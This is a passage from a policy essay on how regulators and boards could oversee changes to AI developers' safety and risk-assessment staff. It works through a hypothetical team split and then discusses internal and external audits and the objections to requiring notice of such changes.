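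California says it cannot get such information from OpenAI. It alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) quotes the state's allegation that OpenAI withheld details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company". CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports OpenAI's reply that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general and that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory had found. Whoever is right, such a dispute is a slow way to learn how a company organised its safety staff, and a regulator that already held a baseline would at least know whom to question.

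### Splitting a team of 40

Suppose a developer releases 12 major models a year and has a risk-assessment team of 40. The team's head reports to an executive who has no role in research or products, meets the board's safety committee every quarter, and can delay a release until managers have answered a concern in writing. Managers propose to split the team among three product groups, sending 16 people to chatbots, 14 to coding agents and 10 to scientific tools. Nobody would lose a job, and the managers expect assessors would see new models sooner.

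A baseline would show what the company had before the split. Each assessor has 180 working days a year for assessments, so the team has 7,200 days in total. Testing takes 500 days for each release, or 6,000 days a year, and combining the findings across risks takes another 800. The baseline also requires at least four biology specialists to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The heads of the product groups plan to use assessors for other work one day in five after the split.

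| Entry in the baseline | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | 40 | 40 |
| Days available, compared with 6,800 needed | 7,200 | 5,760 |
| Biology specialists available for one assessment | 6 | 2 |
| Who sets assessors' pay | Head of risk assessment | Three product heads |
| Who combines the findings | A named deputy | Nobody |
| Route to the board | Quarterly meeting | None |

A headcount would show no change, but the assessors have lost some of their authority, resources, information and access to senior leadership.

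The managers might classify the proposal as minor because it cuts no posts. Under the British nuclear method, the category would depend on the harm a badly planned split could do. If nobody combined the findings, the company could release a model whose abilities were catastrophic only in combination, so the split belongs in the highest category. An independent person would check the category, and a regulator with powers like ONR's would have to agree before anyone moved.

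Someone other than the assessors or the product heads would then review the plan. The reviewer could work through how the new structure would have handled the company's last major release, as HSE suggests testing a reorganised chemical plant against realistic emergencies. For each serious finding, the reviewer would ask who would have made it, who would have heard about it, and who could have delayed the release.

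She might recommend embedding 30 assessors in the product groups, with their pay still under the central head, and keeping ten in a central team. The central team would have 1,800 days, of which combining findings would take 800, leaving about 83 days to challenge each release. Testing would take the embedded assessors 6,000 days, but they would have only 5,400 even if they did no other work, so the company would have to hire four more. The managers would get the early involvement they wanted, and the board could see that also keeping independent challenge would take 10% more staff.

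Now suppose the managers rejected this advice and split the team as planned. The company could track a few indicators each quarter:

| Indicator | Last quarter before the split | Second quarter after it |
|---|---|---|
| Working days with a model before the release decision | 30 | 14 |
| Assessment days for each release | 500 | 430 |
| Written concerns that managers answered with reasons | 9 of 10 | 2 of 4 |
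| Resignations among the 40 assessors | 2 | 5 |
| Serious problems that outsiders found first | 1 of 8 | 4 of 9 |

The managers justified the split by promising earlier sight of models, and the top row shows that this has not happened. The fall from ten written concerns to four would be ambiguous alone, but it is more worrying alongside the last row, because outsiders are finding problems that the assessors missed or did not raise. The resignations are weaker evidence, because if two people normally leave each quarter, five or more would leave by chance in about 5% of quarters. With only three releases a quarter, the board should also read the assessments.

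The board's safety committee should receive all of these records directly from the people who compiled them. A regulator should receive the baseline, the proposal and the review before the change is made, and the indicators afterwards. Under present law, no outside authority would automatically receive any of these records unless the company had put the details in its framework.

OpenAI is a partial exception. Under its agreement with California, senior executives must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and the company must provide timely information about its operations. The office could raise staffing, reporting lines and unanswered concerns at the next meeting without any new law.

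### Internal and external audit

Jonas Schuett, a researcher in AI governance, has made the most detailed proposals for bringing this kind of oversight inside AI companies. His *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023) applies the auditors' model to developers, with researchers and product managers as the first line. In the example, the split moves all 40 assessors from the second line, risk and compliance, to the first and leaves the second empty. Someone who had mapped the three lines beforehand would notice this immediately, even though no assessor had lost their job.

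Schuett argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024) that developers should appoint internal auditors who report to the board rather than to senior managers. The auditors could identify ineffective risk practices, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks, and receive reports from whistleblowers. He acknowledges that auditing slows a company down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on the auditors' ability to recognise bad practice. The auditors would themselves be an independent safety function, so the company could weaken them in the same ways as any other.

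Later proposals also involve outsiders. Siméon Campos and colleagues, in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), treat governance as one of four parts of risk management, alongside identifying, analysing and reducing risks. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team until 2024, and colleagues proposed external audits in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Auditors would use private information to examine a company's practices, at four levels of assurance. The lowest is a limited review over a fixed period, and the highest is continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

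OpenAI has asked California's governor for independent audits and shutdown controls, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. Audits would suit developers' present structures because auditors need no prior agreement on who should report to whom. However, an annual audit finds a reorganisation only after it has happened, and a company that reorganises every four months would do so three times between audits. An auditor would need dated copies of the baseline to reconstruct what each change had removed.

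### Objections to the transfer

Nobody knows how many people an AI developer needs to assess its models, or what qualifications they should have. This is the most common objection to setting a staffing baseline, but a baseline does not depend on an industry standard. ONR already asks each nuclear company to justify its own numbers, and an AI regulator could ask a developer why 40 assessors were necessary in March and 25 were enough in September. The answer would not show whether 40 had been enough. A company might also set its baseline low to leave room for cuts, much as OpenAI wrote a narrower framework for legal purposes than the one it uses itself. Comparing the baseline with the hours assessors worked on recent releases would reveal the most obvious understatements.

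Frequent reorganisation is a harder problem. A notice period of 20 working days is short in nuclear power, where a plant may run for decades, but at the developer in the example it would last about as long as the gap between releases. The regulator could reduce the burden by recording jobs instead of team names in the baseline. The company could then rename or move a team without giving notice, provided the same person still combined the findings, with the same powers and enough time. It would have to give notice when a job disappeared, passed to someone responsible for delivery, or lost more than a set share of its staff over 12 months. The Nimrod case suggests that constant change is itself a reason for more checking.

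Governments have few people who understand frontier AI, and AI companies can pay them more. Checking an organisation takes less of that expertise than testing a model, because an inspector can read minutes, ask who sets an assessor's pay and count unanswered letters. If a regulator sent two inspectors to each of eight developers for 20 days every quarter, it would need 1,280 inspector-days a year, or about seven full-time inspectors. They would still need specialists for some questions, such as whether two biologists are enough, just as the inspectors at Davis-Besse needed corrosion experts. California's right to hire experts at the expense of OpenAI's nonprofit could serve as an example if the state and OpenAI extended it to changes in safety staffing.

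A regulator can review these records privately if companies object that they are confidential. Staffing plans might reveal which capabilities a company is working on, and a list of the people who protect its models would interest spies. The EU's AI Office already receives unredacted frameworks, and SB 53 lets a company redact its public documents if it keeps the originals for five years. The public could get a yearly count of major changes and of those the board's committee had opposed.

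Litigation is a harder problem, because a frank baseline assessment identifies weak points, and a company facing lawsuits from several states has good reason not to write them down. Lawmakers could bar plaintiffs from using the assessment itself while still letting them prove the underlying facts. The effect of immunity on American pilots' reports of near-collisions suggests that such protection can work, though it would also make some negligence harder to prove in court.

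A duty to report the closure of safety teams could discourage companies from creating them, because a developer with no risk-assessment team would have nothing to report, while one with a strong team would have to explain every cut. Regulators can avoid this by requiring every large developer to fill certain roles, including someone who combines the risk-assessment findings and someone outside the delivery teams who can demand a written answer. The EU Code comes close by listing responsibilities, but it lets companies decide what staffing is appropriate.

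Finally, ONR can halt a reorganisation because the company needs a licence from ONR to operate, but AI developers in the United States have no comparable licence. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. The EU has more leverage because, since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to make a developer restrict or withdraw a model that breaches the AI Act. However, that is a drastic response to a change in reporting lines, and a court might find it disproportionate.

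Advance notice can be useful to a regulator even without a veto, as when a European bank removes its head of risk. In May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations, asked California's attorney general to revisit the agreement with OpenAI. If the attorney general and OpenAI reopen it, they could extend the duty to give advance notice of changes to the Safety and Security Committee's authority so that it also covers changes to the staff whose evidence the committee relies on. OpenAI would have to consent, but it would not have to give the state a veto over its organisational structure.
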